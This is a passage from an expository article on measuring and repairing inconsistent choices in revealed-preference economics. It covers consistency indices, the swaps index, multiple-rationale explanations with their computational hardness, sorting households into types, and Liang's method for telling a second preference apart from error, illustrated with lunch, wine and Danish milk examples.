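| Varian, average cut | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Money pump | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Minimum cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The Houtman–Maks index is the same for all four shoppers. The other scores rate B as more consistent than A, which seems right.

The shopper's record in the last column violates GARP, yet three of its scores are perfect. One of the passed-over bundles cost exactly as much as the bundle the shopper bought, so even the smallest cut to that budget breaks the cycle. *Revealed Rationality* describes this flaw in the CCEI and shows that drawing prices at random avoids it, because exact ties then have zero probability. The money pump index is positive whenever GARP fails, but like the Houtman–Maks index, it can jump when a purchase changes slightly. Changing the first purchase to (3.99, 4.02) lowers it from 0.125 to zero.

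A near-perfect score can also mean little. Dean and Martin computed the minimum cost index for 977 households in Denver over 24 months. The average was only 0.16% of spending, but simulated shoppers who chose at random from the same budgets averaged just 0.45%. A typical household was more consistent than only 73% of its random counterparts.

### Counting the better options

As Dean and Martin note, the measures of Afriat and Varian need choices from budgets, so they can't be used for the shift worker's ten lunches. The *swaps index* of Apesteguia and Ballester needs only menus. For any ordering, it counts the options on the menu that rank above the one the person took. These are the options that would have to swap places with the chosen one to make the choice optimal. In symbols, the index is

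min over P of Σ f(A, a) · |{x in A : x P a}|

where P is an ordering, "x P a" means that P ranks x above a, and f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the person chose a from menu A.

| Ordering, best first | Lunches to delete | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| salad, pasta, burger | 4 | 5 |
| salad, burger, pasta | 5 | 5 |
| burger, salad, pasta | 5 | 5 |
| pasta, salad, burger | 5 | 6 |
| pasta, burger, salad | 6 | 6 |
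| burger, pasta, salad | 6 | 6 |

Deletion selects only "salad, pasta, burger", but three orderings tie when we count swaps. The difference comes from one lunch, the evening burger from the full menu. "Salad, pasta, burger" ranks the burger last, so this lunch counts as one error under deletion but takes two swaps, because both other dishes rank above the burger. The extra swap removes that ordering's lead. All three tied orderings rank salad above pasta, but one puts the burger first, one second and one last.

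Finding the fewest swaps is equivalent to the *minimum feedback arc set* problem, which is well known in computer science. The goal is to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. Here the arrows are the eleven pairwise comparisons in the ten lunches, one from each two-dish menu and two from the full menu. Any ordering contradicts one comparison for each swap it needs, so the smallest number of comparisons that must be dropped is also the smallest number of swaps.

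Salad beat pasta by two choices to one, so an ordering contradicts one of those choices if it ranks salad above pasta and two if it doesn't. Pasta and the burger each beat the other twice, as do salad and the burger, so every ordering contradicts two choices from each of those pairs. The orderings that rank salad above pasta therefore tie at five contradicted choices, and the others contradict six.

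Voting theorists use the same calculation to combine the ballots of many voters. The result, called a *Kemeny ranking*, is the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences. The swaps method treats each of a person's choices as a partial ballot that ranks the chosen option above the rest of the menu. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard in general, as is finding the largest consistent subset. However, the calculation needs only a table of how often each option was chosen over each other option, and this table doesn't grow as the person makes more choices between the same options.

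### Each repair assumes a kind of mistake

Deletion and swaps give different answers because they correspond to different theories of error. Suppose a person is q times as likely to choose any other option on the menu as their favourite, where q is less than 1. Each choice that isn't the favourite then multiplies the probability of the record by q. The ordering that makes the record most probable is therefore the one with the fewest errors, which is the one deletion finds.

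If each option is instead q times as likely to be chosen as the one ranked just above it on the menu, the second-best option is q times as likely as the best, and the third-best is q² times as likely. The most probable ordering is then the one with the fewest swaps. So, given the same choices, an analyst who thinks that people in a hurry grab anything should delete choices, while an analyst who thinks that people usually come close to their favourite should count swaps.

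The other repairs also imply views about error. Each one below looks for the ordering with the lowest total cost.

| Repair | Cost of a choice that isn't the best available | How the costs combine | Mistakes it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1 | average | lapses in which all other options are equally likely |
| Swaps, or fewest dropped comparisons | number of better options on the menu | average | near misses |
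| CCEI (as 1 − e) | saving on the cheapest better bundle, as a share of the budget | worst case | failing to notice savings below a fixed percentage |
| Varian, average cut | the same | average | attention that varies between purchases |
| Minimum cost | total saving over all better bundles in the record | sum, divided by total spending | cheap mistakes that are more common than expensive ones |

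Apesteguia and Ballester argue that their index should be the default, and they support this with a theorem. Suppose a person has one true ordering and, for any two options, chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that offer both. Then no ordering needs fewer swaps than the true one, and if the record covers every menu, every other ordering needs more. They prove that several standard models of error meet this condition, including models with random noise in the utilities and models where the person occasionally chooses the wrong option by accident.

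Deletion can fail under the same condition. Suppose that a second worker, whose true ordering is "salad, pasta, burger", chooses 15 lunches. Five are from a menu of pasta and burger, and the worker takes pasta twice and the burger three times. Ten are from the full menu, and the worker takes salad six times, pasta three times and the burger once. Overall, the worker chooses pasta five times and the burger four times. But deletion selects "salad, burger, pasta", because it explains nine lunches and the true ordering explains only eight. Swaps recovers the true ordering, which needs eight swaps in total, while the other needs nine.

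Deletion goes wrong because, under either of these two orderings, it discards the four full-menu lunches where the worker didn't take salad. When the worker missed the salad, they usually took pasta rather than a burger, and Swaps uses that as evidence about how they rank the two.

This is a good argument for counting swaps if people make the right kind of mistakes, but they may not. Apesteguia and Ballester give the example of people who consider only some of the options. Someone may rarely order the dish they would like most because it is on a page of the menu that few people read, and the swaps method would then rank it too low. For such cases, Apesteguia and Ballester propose a version of the index that gives different options different weights.

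Whether one choice should ever count as two mistakes is also debatable. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that seven conditions single out the swaps index, up to a choice of scale. Under one of these conditions, a slight inconsistency in choosing the burger from a menu of burger, salad and pasta must count as much as choosing it over salad and, separately, over pasta. They defend this condition because welfare economics builds on comparisons between pairs. But if the worker simply wasn't paying attention, they made one mistake, and counting it twice gives large menus too much influence.

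Both repairs start from an assumption that is false for the first shift worker. The theorem requires a single true ordering, but this worker has one ordering for midday and another for the evening.

### Editing a graph of preferences

*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a post by niplav on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to repair preferences that are already known but inconsistent. The method represents the preferences as a graph, with an arrow from a to b if the agent prefers a to b. It then looks for the consistent ordering that requires adding or deleting the fewest arrows. niplav calls the result a "turning" of the original preferences.

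The draft's algorithm tries every possible ordering, which niplav admits is infeasible for more than a few options. niplav wonders whether the feedback arc set problem might help, and it does. If the graph has no arrow between two options, the repair must add one, and if it has arrows both ways, the repair must delete one. Both repairs take one edit, whichever option ends up ranked higher. Only unopposed arrows affect which ordering is nearest, since keeping one takes no edits and reversing it takes two. The nearest ordering is therefore the one that contradicts the fewest unopposed arrows, and software for the feedback arc set problem can find it.

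Several orderings are often tied for closest to the person's preferences. niplav calls the number of tied orderings the "confusion" of the preferences, and it averages about 3.4 over all graphs with four options. The ten lunches have the highest possible confusion. The worker chose each dish over each other dish at least once, so the graph has arrows both ways between every pair, and all six orderings are equally close. For the same lunches, deletion found one best ordering and swaps found three. The graph leaves more orderings tied because it records only whether the worker ever chose one dish over another, not how often.

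It also can't represent preferences that depend on the menu. niplav gives the example of an agent who prefers a to b when those are the only options, but b to a when c is also available. The diner who switches to steak when the menu offers frog's legs has such preferences, and forcing one ordering on the diner would remove a sensible response to the menu.

One comment on the post argues that people's preferences about their own preferences should help determine the repair, rather than always choosing the smallest edit. Another suggests penalizing some edits more than others, for example by making the penalty for removing an arrow 1.5 times the penalty for adding one. Any such penalty is again a theory of error, which the graph doesn't supply.

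### Do the scores measure a stable trait?

The repairs' scores are perhaps surprisingly similar, given that the repairs rest on different theories. Dean and Martin compared several of the scores for the Denver households using *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two scores put people in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. No two scores had a correlation below 0.80. The minimum cost index correlated more strongly with the CCEI (0.91) and the Houtman–Maks index (0.84) than those two did with each other.

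This agreement is only about how consistent people are. Two repairs can give a person equally bad scores and still recover opposite rankings, so the choice of repair can change the inferred preferences even when the scores are highly correlated.

Economists have used these scores to measure how well people make decisions, and have related the scores to income, wealth and education. That makes sense only if a person's score is reasonably stable. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested this with eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. A share of at least 0.75 is usually considered good.

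In the main experiment, 148 people divided money between themselves and their best friend 40 times, then did it again in the same session. Across three ways of displaying the choices, the reliability of their scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 for the CCEI and from 0.34 to 0.64 for the Houtman–Maks index. When 97 of these people returned about five months later, reliability over those five months was 0.51 for the CCEI and 0.53 for the Houtman–Maks index, about the same as within a session.

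So the scores measure something stable, but not precisely enough to tell individuals apart. Nitsch and colleagues tentatively attribute this to people being too similar, since most scored high and scores varied little. In support, they found that letting people revise some of their choices did not make the scores more reliable. Assuming the average for everyone predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as using that person's previous score. An assistant estimating how error-prone its user is would therefore do better to start from the population average than to rely on one short test.

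Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that correlations between waste and other traits can change sign when the analyst measures waste in dollars instead of percentages, though experimental data were less sensitive to this change.

The scores carry over even less well from one setting to another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, obtained records of two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The same people then made 22 choices in an experiment, dividing tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The average CCEI was 0.95 in the supermarket and 0.94 in the experiment, but a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other.

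| Comparison | People | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment and supermarket, CCEI | 1,055 | −0.01 |
| Experiment and supermarket, Houtman–Maks | 1,055 | 0.05 |
| Experiment and supermarket, money pump | 1,055 | −0.01 |
| Experiment and supermarket, minimum cost | 1,055 | −0.01 |
| Between three experimental tasks (risk, sharing, food), CCEI | 302 | 0.25 to 0.41 |
| Between food categories in the supermarket, CCEI | 822 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
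| Between periods in the supermarket, CCEI | 938 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

Noise probably isn't the only reason the supermarket and experimental scores look unrelated, although it does pull any correlation towards zero. Suppose the reliability of the supermarket scores is only about 0.15, in line with the correlations between periods, and that of the experimental scores is about 0.5. If both measured the same trait, their correlation should still be about √(0.15 × 0.5), or 0.27, which would be easy to detect in 1,055 people. This rough calculation suggests that consistency in an experiment and consistency in a shop are largely different traits.

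One reason may be that some of the inconsistency in the shop isn't error. Chen and colleagues split each customer's purchases into those made around meal times and those made at other hours. Combining the two groups lowered the CCEI by 0.035, compared with 0.030 when the groups were split at random. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that some customers want different food at different times of day.

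## How many preference orderings does it take to explain every choice?

The repairs described so far keep one ordering and treat every choice that doesn't fit it as a mistake. An analyst can instead assume that the person made no mistakes but may have had several orderings. Kalai and colleagues introduced this approach, which explains a record of choices by multiple rationales, each of which is an ordering. Every choice must be best under at least one of these orderings, but the definition doesn't specify which ordering applies when.

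Some set of orderings can always explain every choice, because an analyst could give each choice its own ordering. That would explain nothing, so Kalai and colleagues look for the smallest set. If one ordering is enough, the person is rational in the usual sense. The explanation becomes less useful as the number of orderings required grows.

It takes two orderings to explain the choices of the diner who prefers chicken to steak unless frog's legs are on the menu. One ordering applies to menus with frog's legs and the other to menus without.

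Another of Kalai and colleagues' examples is a person who picks the most moral option unless it would leave them too badly off, in which case they pick whatever is best for themselves. Again there are two orderings, one moral and one selfish. But suppose the person instead picks the most moral option if it is moral *enough*, and otherwise picks whatever is best for themselves. This rule still involves two motives, but one ordering explains all the choices, so the number of orderings is not a count of motives. The ordering ranks the sufficiently moral options first, by how moral they are, and then the rest by self-interest.

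### Why a large number means little

With N options, N orderings are always enough, since the analyst can write one ordering for each option with that option at the top. Kalai and colleagues show how to save one. They assume a single choice from each possible menu, and the construction goes as follows:

1. Take any option b that the person does not choose from the full menu.
2. For each other option a, write an ordering that puts a first, b second and the rest in any order. This makes N − 1 orderings.
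3. If the person chose some option other than b, the ordering that starts with that option explains the choice.
4. If the person chose b, the menu was not the full one, so at least one option x was missing. In the ordering that starts with x, b comes second, which makes it the best option on that menu.

The construction works for anyone, including a person who chooses at random. So if it takes N − 1 orderings to explain a person's recorded choices, the analyst learns only that those choices have no structure of this kind.

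Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of conceivable choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 orderings can explain tends to zero. To see why, suppose N − 2 orderings were enough. An analyst can always adjust them so that each has a different top option, which leaves two options, a and b, that top none of them. Let T be the set of top options from the orderings that rank a above b. Then the person can never choose a when the menu contains b and all of T, because the orderings that rank a above b each have a top option on the menu that beats a, and in all the others b beats a.

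We can label the two options so that T contains at most half of the top options. There are then at least 2^((N−2)/2) menus from which the person must never choose a, but someone choosing at random would almost certainly choose a from at least one of them. With 20 options, the bound in the proof implies that fewer than 0.2% of patterns can be explained with fewer than 19 orderings.

A small number of orderings is informative for the same reason, but what counts as small depends on the record. In *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, Demuynck (2010) simulated people choosing at random from six menus drawn from six options. The table shows the share of these random records that a given number of orderings could explain.

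| Chance of each option being on a menu | 1 ordering | 2 orderings | 3 orderings | 4 orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 84.3% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 1.4% | 68.0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 40% | 17.0% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 56.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

An explanation with two orderings is some evidence of structure when the menus are long, but one with three is almost none. When the menus are short, even two orderings can explain nearly any set of choices. Like the Houtman–Maks index, the number of orderings needs to be compared with its value for random choices from the same menus.

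### The ten lunches need two

The shift worker's lunches fail this comparison badly. No single ordering explains all ten, but the midday ordering, "salad, pasta, burger", and its evening reverse together do, so the smallest number of orderings needed is two.

But there are only three dishes, so N − 1 is also two. The worker sometimes chose differently from the same menu, which the N − 1 result doesn't allow for, but the construction still works if there is a dish the worker never took from the full menu. The worker saw the full menu only once, so there are two such dishes. Two orderings would therefore explain any of the 1,536 ways to choose from these ten menus.

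The construction produces a different pair of orderings, "pasta, salad, burger" and "burger, salad, pasta", which also explains all ten lunches but groups some midday choices with evening ones. An assistant that doesn't know the time of each choice has no evidence here that the worker has two preferences, let alone which two. The reason to believe in the midday and evening orderings is that they divide the lunches exactly by time of day.

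### The second-cheapest wine

Some people order the second-cheapest wine, perhaps because they suspect that the cheapest is bad. Sen gives a similar example of a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. Both follow a simple rule that uses a single ordering, by price or by size. But Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining such choices from every menu drawn from N options takes log₂ N orderings, rounded up.

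For wines at $10, $20, $30 and $40, two orderings are enough:

- $20, $10, $40, $30
- $30, $40, $10, $20

If the list includes both cheaper wines, the diner takes the $20 one. If it offers only the two expensive wines, the diner takes the $40 one. The first ordering predicts both choices. If the list has exactly one of the cheaper wines, the diner takes the cheapest of the other wines, as the second ordering predicts.

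Doubling the number of wines adds one ordering. The old orderings, extended to include the new wines, explain choices from lists that have either no wines or at least two from the cheaper half. The new ordering explains choices from lists that have exactly one wine from that half. It therefore takes four orderings to explain every choice with sixteen wines, and seven with a hundred.

The proof that fewer orderings are not enough compares each wine with the most expensive one. No wine can rank above the most expensive in every ordering, because the diner takes the most expensive wine whenever it is one of only two on the list. Kalai and colleagues also show that no two wines can rank above it in exactly the same orderings. If two did, no ordering would explain the diner's choice from a list of those two and the most expensive. Each other wine therefore needs its own set of orderings in which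 it ranks above the most expensive. That set can be empty but can't include all n orderings, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets and so at most 2ⁿ − 1 other wines.

Four is far below the maximum of 15 for sixteen wines, which correctly indicates that the choices follow a pattern. But the orderings themselves are misleading, because nobody prefers wines in the order $20, $10, $40, $30. An assistant that stored four such rankings could not place a new wine in them, even though the diner's rule already covers it.

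Counting orderings can also miss a pattern entirely. Kalai and colleagues consider a voter who lines up the candidates from left to right and always picks the middle one, leaving out menus with an even number of candidates. Explaining these choices takes more than N − 6√N orderings and at most N − √N + 1, where N is the total number of candidates. With 400 candidates, that is between 281 and 381, which is not far from the 399 that random choice would typically need. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the voter is better described as balancing two opposite orderings on every menu. Multiple rationales can't represent this balance, because each choice has to be the best under a single ordering.

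Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the method is crude. If they knew that the tea-party guest worried about looking greedy, they would add this to the description of each slice and drop the extra orderings, however few there were. They also note that the explanation of the frog's-legs diner is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each ordering applies. Kopylov (2019) builds on this point in *Minimal Rationalizations*, objecting that an ordering's meaning is unclear if the method doesn't specify when a person uses it.

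### Colouring the choices

Sorting the choices into groups is an easier way to find the smallest number of orderings than searching through rankings. One ordering can explain a group of choices if the group contains no cycle, so we divide the choices into as few cycle-free groups as possible. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, proved that finding the fewest orderings is equivalent to finding the fewest cycle-free groups, which lets economists use methods from graph theory.

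This is a kind of colouring problem from graph theory. Each observation is a node, and a link joins every set of observations that no single ordering can explain. Each node gets a colour, which stands for an ordering, and no linked set can be all one colour. The smallest number of colours that works is the smallest number of orderings needed to explain every choice.

Two choices that conflict directly need different orderings, just as neighbouring countries on a map need different colours. A longer cycle only prevents all of its choices from sharing one ordering. If someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, one ordering can explain any two of these choices but not all three. An analyst who checked only for direct conflicts would find none here and wrongly conclude that one ordering was enough.

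For the lunches, we can colour the midday choices blue and the evening choices red. Neither group contains a cycle, so each of the 22 cycles includes both colours, as the rule requires.

### Hard from two orderings upward

Testing whether a single ordering explains every choice is fast, but Apesteguia and Ballester proved that finding the smallest number of orderings is NP-hard, just like finding the largest consistent subset. The quarrelling guests from the proof about consistent subsets can also illustrate this proof. This time the host invites everyone and wants to use as few tables as possible, so long as no table has two people who have quarrelled with each other.

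For each guest, the proof creates a menu that lists the guest, everyone they have quarrelled with, and a filler option found on no other menu. The imagined chooser picks the guest. If two guests have quarrelled, each is on the other's menu, so the choices from those two menus contradict each other and need different orderings. Guests who can share a table need only one ordering, with all of them at the top, because each of their menus contains only one of them. The smallest number of orderings therefore equals the smallest number of tables, and the seating problem is known to be NP-hard.

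Knowing a person's choice from every possible menu makes the problem easier in theory. Apesteguia and Ballester show that trying all combinations of orderings then takes *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the input size but much more slowly than an exponential. The running time is modest relative to the input mostly because the input is already enormous. Fifteen options make more than 32,000 menus, and nobody will observe a person choosing from all of them. Even for ten options, the method might have to try more than 10⁴⁷ sets of eight orderings.

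Demuynck proved that, in the worst case, deciding whether even two orderings explain a record is as hard as the general problem. The same is true for any larger number of orderings.

The proof for two orderings starts from a puzzle about switches that is known to be hard. Each rule names three switches, which can't be all on or all off. Demuynck translates each switch into a group of choices whose conflicts leave only two ways to assign orderings to them, one for "on" and one for "off". Each rule becomes three choices that form a cycle, like the one with tea, coffee and juice. One ordering can't explain all three choices, so the three switches can't all be in the same position.

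These three-way cycles make it hard to test whether two orderings are enough. If all conflicts were between pairs of choices, the test would be easy. The computer would colour one choice blue, everything that conflicts with it red, everything that conflicts with those blue, and so on until it finished or found two conflicting choices with the same colour. With three colours, the test is hard even if all conflicts are between pairs.

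For records of moderate size, Demuynck proposes an integer programme. For each of the K orderings and each pair of options, a 0–1 variable records which option ranks higher, and further variables record which ordering explains each choice. The constraints keep every ordering free of cycles, assign every choice to an ordering, and require the chosen option to rank above everything else on its menu in that ordering. The analyst tries K = 1, then K = 2, and so on until the programme has a solution, which also gives the orderings themselves.

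Kopylov avoids the hardness by asking for different data, namely every option that the person would sometimes take from each menu. Together, the orderings must pick all of these options and no others. With this stricter requirement, Kopylov's method finds the smallest set of at most k orderings, or shows that there is none, in time that grows as N^(k+1), where N is the number of options. It needs data only on menus with up to k + 1 options. For the shift worker, the analyst would have to offer each menu often enough to learn which options the worker sometimes takes, instead of recording a single choice.

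### Taking out the largest consistent subset, again and again

The methods for finding a maximum consistent subset can be applied repeatedly as a shortcut. The first round removes the largest set of choices that one ordering explains, and each later round removes the largest such set from the choices that remain, until none are left. Each removed set has its own ordering, and together these orderings explain every choice. The number of rounds is therefore an upper bound on the smallest number of orderings needed.

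For the ten lunches, the first round removes the six midday choices and the second removes the four evening ones, so the shortcut finds the minimum. It can also miss it. Suppose a different person makes these six choices:

| Menu | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| pizza, soup | soup | 2 |
| curry, noodles | noodles | 2 |
| pizza, curry, soup | pizza | 1 |
| pizza, curry, noodles | curry | 1 |

The first four choices are the largest consistent subset, and an ordering such as "soup, noodles, pizza, curry" explains them. The remaining two choices contradict each other, since one is pizza over curry and the other is curry over pizza. Each needs its own ordering, for a total of three.

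Yet two orderings are enough. "Noodles, pizza, curry, soup" explains the pizza and both choices of noodles, and "soup, curry, pizza, noodles" explains the curry and both choices of soup. The shortcut does not find these orderings because each explains only three choices. It starts with an ordering that explains four, which removes the choices that could have been grouped with the pizza and with the curry.

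If two orderings can explain a record, one of them explains at least half of whatever choices are left, so each round removes at least half, and a record of 50 choices takes at most six rounds. This bound is little help in deciding whether a record needs two orderings or three, and each round requires solving a problem that is itself NP-hard.

If an analyst can find four choices that all conflict with one another, no two of them can share an ordering, so explaining the record takes at least four orderings. This lower bound narrows the range, and when it equals the upper bound, the number is exact. In *How many types are there?*, Crawford and Pendakur (2013) compute both bounds for Danish households' milk purchases.

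### Sorting people into types

Crawford and Pendakur's data come from many households, and economists have mostly used these methods to sort people rather than one person's choices. In this work, a *type* is a group of people whose combined choices one utility function can explain. Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, draws a graph that links purchases that directly conflict. He proves that the smallest number of groups needed to separate every conflicting pair equals the smallest number of colours needed to give linked purchases different colours. He then uses cluster analysis to assign people to types. He applies the method to Dutch data on work and wages to estimate the lowest wage at which people of a given type would take a job.

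Linking only direct conflicts makes the graph easier to draw. This loses nothing when there are just two goods, such as free time and money, but with more goods it can miss longer cycles and give too few types.

Pairs of households in Seror's sample of 480 were nearly always consistent with each other (0.99 on average), but they were assigned to the same type much less often (0.37). The assignment to types also takes longer cycles into account.

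To get the second figure, Seror drew one random month from each household and went through the households in random order. Each household joined the first group whose purchases were consistent with its own, or started a new group if there was none. Seror repeated this 500 times and counted how often each pair of households ended up in the same group.

Much of the gap of 0.62 could come from accidents of sorting rather than differences in tastes. Two households with identical tastes can easily land in different groups. If one joins a group early and a third household with other tastes follows it in, the second may conflict with the newcomer and have to go elsewhere. In Seror's simulations, such accidents produced a gap of about 0.44 between consumers with the *same* tastes. Those simulations had only 100 consumers and two goods, so subtracting 0.44 from 0.62 would not give a reliable estimate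 of how much tastes contribute to the households' gap.

Sampling more purchases from each person makes it much easier to tell types of consumer apart. In simulations with five types and one purchase from each consumer per draw, pairs of the same type shared a group only 1.07 times as often as pairs of different types. With ten purchases each, the ratio rose to 11, and with 25, to more than 500.

The results for particular pairs also depend on how the analyst forms the groups. Seror compared the sorting rule with three versions of the shortcut from the previous section, which repeatedly removes the largest consistent group of consumers. The versions differ only in how they break ties. In simulations, two rules' figures for the same pairs had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.80. Seror concludes that a figure for two particular households can't be defended as the distance between their preferences,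 because another equally reasonable rule would give a different figure.

Broader patterns changed less. The simulated consumers differed along a similar main dimension under all the rules. In a subsample of 300 of the real households, the patterns for large families and for young households kept the same sign under all four rules, while a smaller one for college education changed sign. The patterns that held could still be due to chance. When Seror shuffled the labels among households alike in their other recorded characteristics, neither the large-family pattern nor the young-household pattern stood out clearly from the shuffled results.

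Seror's method also assumes that each household has one fixed preference. If it were applied to the shift worker, some draws would pick a midday lunch and others an evening one. The method would then group the worker sometimes with people who like salad and sometimes with people who like burgers, and would rate the worker as moderately similar to both.

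## Can a second preference be told apart from error?

Looking for the maximum consistent subset of choices assumes that the person has a single preference, while looking for multiple rationales assumes that they make no errors. Most people probably have more than one preference and also make mistakes, so the first method tends to find too few orderings and the second too many. Liang proposes a method in between, which adds an ordering only if it explains enough choices that would otherwise count as errors.

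### A price for every ordering

Let ε(k) be the smallest number of choices that any set of k orderings leaves unexplained. Liang's method picks the number of orderings, k, that minimises

k + λε(k)

and takes the smaller k if there is a tie. The weight λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. An extra ordering adds 1 to the total, and every further choice it explains takes off λ. An ordering is therefore worth adding if it explains more than 1/λ choices that the others don't.

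For the shift worker's ten lunches, the best single ordering leaves the four evening lunches unexplained, so ε(1) = 4. The midday and evening orderings together explain all ten, so ε(2) = 0. The total is 1 + 4λ with one ordering and 2 with two. The method therefore infers a second ordering when λ is above 1/4, meaning the analyst accepts fewer than four lunches as enough evidence for an ordering.

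Both older methods are special cases. If λ is below 1/ε(1), a second ordering is not worth adding even if it would explain every leftover choice, so the result is the maximum consistent subset. If λ is above 1, leaving a single choice unexplained is penalized more than adding an ordering, so the method adds orderings until every choice is explained, which gives the solution of Kalai and colleagues.

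### Two preferences and some noise

Liang illustrates the method with simulated diners, based on the frog's-legs example. The menus draw on ten main dishes, and some also offer frog's legs, which nobody orders. The diners prefer dishes that are hard to cook when frog's legs are on the menu, and easy ones otherwise. They also make occasional mistakes. From a menu of three dishes, they choose their favourite about 86% of the time, the second-best 12% and the worst 2%.

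| Number of orderings | Choices left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.04% |

One ordering explains 47% of the choices, and two explain 93%. The third and fourth add only about three percentage points each, and by Liang's count a perfect fit takes six. Liang's *error–preference trade-off graph* plots unexplained choices against the number of orderings. The line drops steeply up to two orderings and then flattens, and Liang takes this bend as a sign that the diners have two real preferences.

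Both older methods would misdescribe these diners. A Houtman–Maks index of 0.47 makes them look very irrational, although most of their choices are what they want at the time. An analyst who explained their choices with six orderings would treat their slips as genuine wishes, so an assistant might recommend a dish that neither of their real preferences ranks first on that menu.

Using the wrong number of orderings also makes predictions worse. Liang simulated a person who followed one ordering in one context and its reverse in another, with almost no errors, and included the context in the record. After training on 20 choices, a single ordering predicted 47% of new choices correctly. Liang's method predicted 95% when an ordering had to explain at least 10% of the choices, but only 78% when it had to explain 30%, presumably because the stricter setting sometimes missed the second ordering.

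A second simulated person had the same ordering in all five contexts but made frequent mistakes. An analyst who chose a separate ordering for each context to minimise unexplained choices would have predicted 64% of new choices correctly, compared with 77% to 84% for Liang's method. Liang kept both examples simple, so that one of the older methods could do as well as the new one in each. The advantage of the new method is that the analyst doesn't need to know in advance which kind of person made the choices.

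### When the method finds the right number

Liang proves that the method recovers the true number of orderings under certain conditions, if the record is long enough. The theorem uses four quantities:

- n is the number of observed choices, from menus drawn at random.
- K is the number of orderings the person has. One of them is active at each choice, with probabilities that can depend on the menu.
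- p is the error rate, an upper limit on the probability that the person fails to follow the active ordering.
- d is the *differentiation* of the orderings, which measures how much evidence of their differences the record contains.

Suppose a person picks K different options, one from each of K menus that all contain those K options. A single ordering can explain at most one of these choices, so the group needs K orderings. Differentiation, d, is the largest number of such groups that can be formed from a long record without errors, using no choice twice, divided by the number of choices in the record. It is at most 1/K, because each group uses K choices.

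With two orderings, each group is a pair of directly conflicting choices. The ten lunches contain at most four such pairs if no lunch is used twice. These are the same pairs we used to show why a single ordering must leave four lunches out. If the worker kept choosing lunches in the same proportions, d would be 0.4.

The theorem applies if p < d(1 − p)^K. The analyst picks any share p̃ between these two values and sets λ = 1/(p̃n), so that an ordering must explain at least a share p̃ of the record. As n grows, the probability that the method finds exactly K orderings approaches 1.

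If the shift worker errs 5% of the time, the upper limit is 0.4 × 0.95², or about 36%. Any required share between 5% and 36% would then eventually give the right answer. The condition fails once the error rate exceeds about 23%.

The proof has two parts:

1. *The method doesn't find too many orderings.* The K true orderings explain everything except errors, and a long record contains at most about pn of those. An ordering has to explain p̃n choices, which is more than pn, so even one that explained every error would not be worth adding.
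2. *The method doesn't find too few.* A group of K conflicting choices contains no errors with probability at least (1 − p)^K, so about d(1 − p)^K n groups or more are free of errors. Each ordering can explain only one choice per group, so every missing ordering leaves at least one more choice unexplained in each of these groups. That comes to more than p̃n choices.

Both parts use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result implying that these counts are very unlikely to be far from their averages in a long record. The second part does not account for the errors that even the K true orderings leave unexplained, so values of p̃ near the upper limit are risky. Liang's rule of thumb of slightly overestimating the error rate mostly avoids this problem.

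The proof works because choices that come from a second preference agree with one another, while random errors often contradict one another. One more ordering can therefore explain most of the choices from a second preference, but each further ordering explains only a few of the errors. In the simulation, the second ordering explained 46% of all choices, and the remaining 7% took four more orderings to explain.

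The more orderings a person has, the lower their error rate must be for those orderings to be told apart from error. Under Liang's bound, a person with five orderings can err at most about 10% of the time, and a person with more than ten at most about 5%. Liang notes that the bound could be improved.

The orderings also have to disagree in ways that show up in the observed choices. In one of Liang's examples, a person ranks options A, B and C in three ways, as ABC, ACB and CBA. Every choice that follows ACB also fits one of the other two orderings, so no amount of data would reveal it. Two orderings also can't be told apart if the person only sees menus on which they agree. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) gives a related condition for populations made up of hidden types. One set of its results requires that each type can be matched with a different option that the type might choose.

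### Danish milk

Liang applies the method to Crawford and Pendakur's data on 500 Danish households, each with one month's purchases of six kinds of milk. The best single ordering leaves 179 households unexplained, two orderings leave 79, and five leave none. The table adds the figures for three and four orderings, which follow from the ranges of λ that Liang reports.

| Orderings | Households unexplained | Newly explained | Assumed error rate that gives this answer |
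|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 | above 20% |
| 2 | 79 | 100 | 10.6% to 20% |
| 3 | 26 | 53 | 3.6% to 10.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | below 1.6% |

If the analyst assumes an error rate of 5%, each ordering has to explain at least 25 households. The third explains 53 more and the fourth only 18, so the method keeps three orderings. Liang argues that the last two of Crawford and Pendakur's five orderings are better understood as noise, because keeping the fourth would require an error rate of 3.6% or less.

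That conclusion is only as reliable as the assumed error rate. A 3% rate would give four orderings, and a 15% rate would give two. The counts of unexplained households are also approximate, although Crawford and Pendakur's lower bounds suggest they are close.

These data pool the purchases of different households, so at best the three orderings describe three kinds of household. The data demonstrate the method well, but they are not evidence that any one person has three preferences. Pooling also changes what counts as an "error", since the eight households that only the fifth ordering explains may have unusual tastes and have bought exactly the milk they wanted.

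### Choosing the error rate

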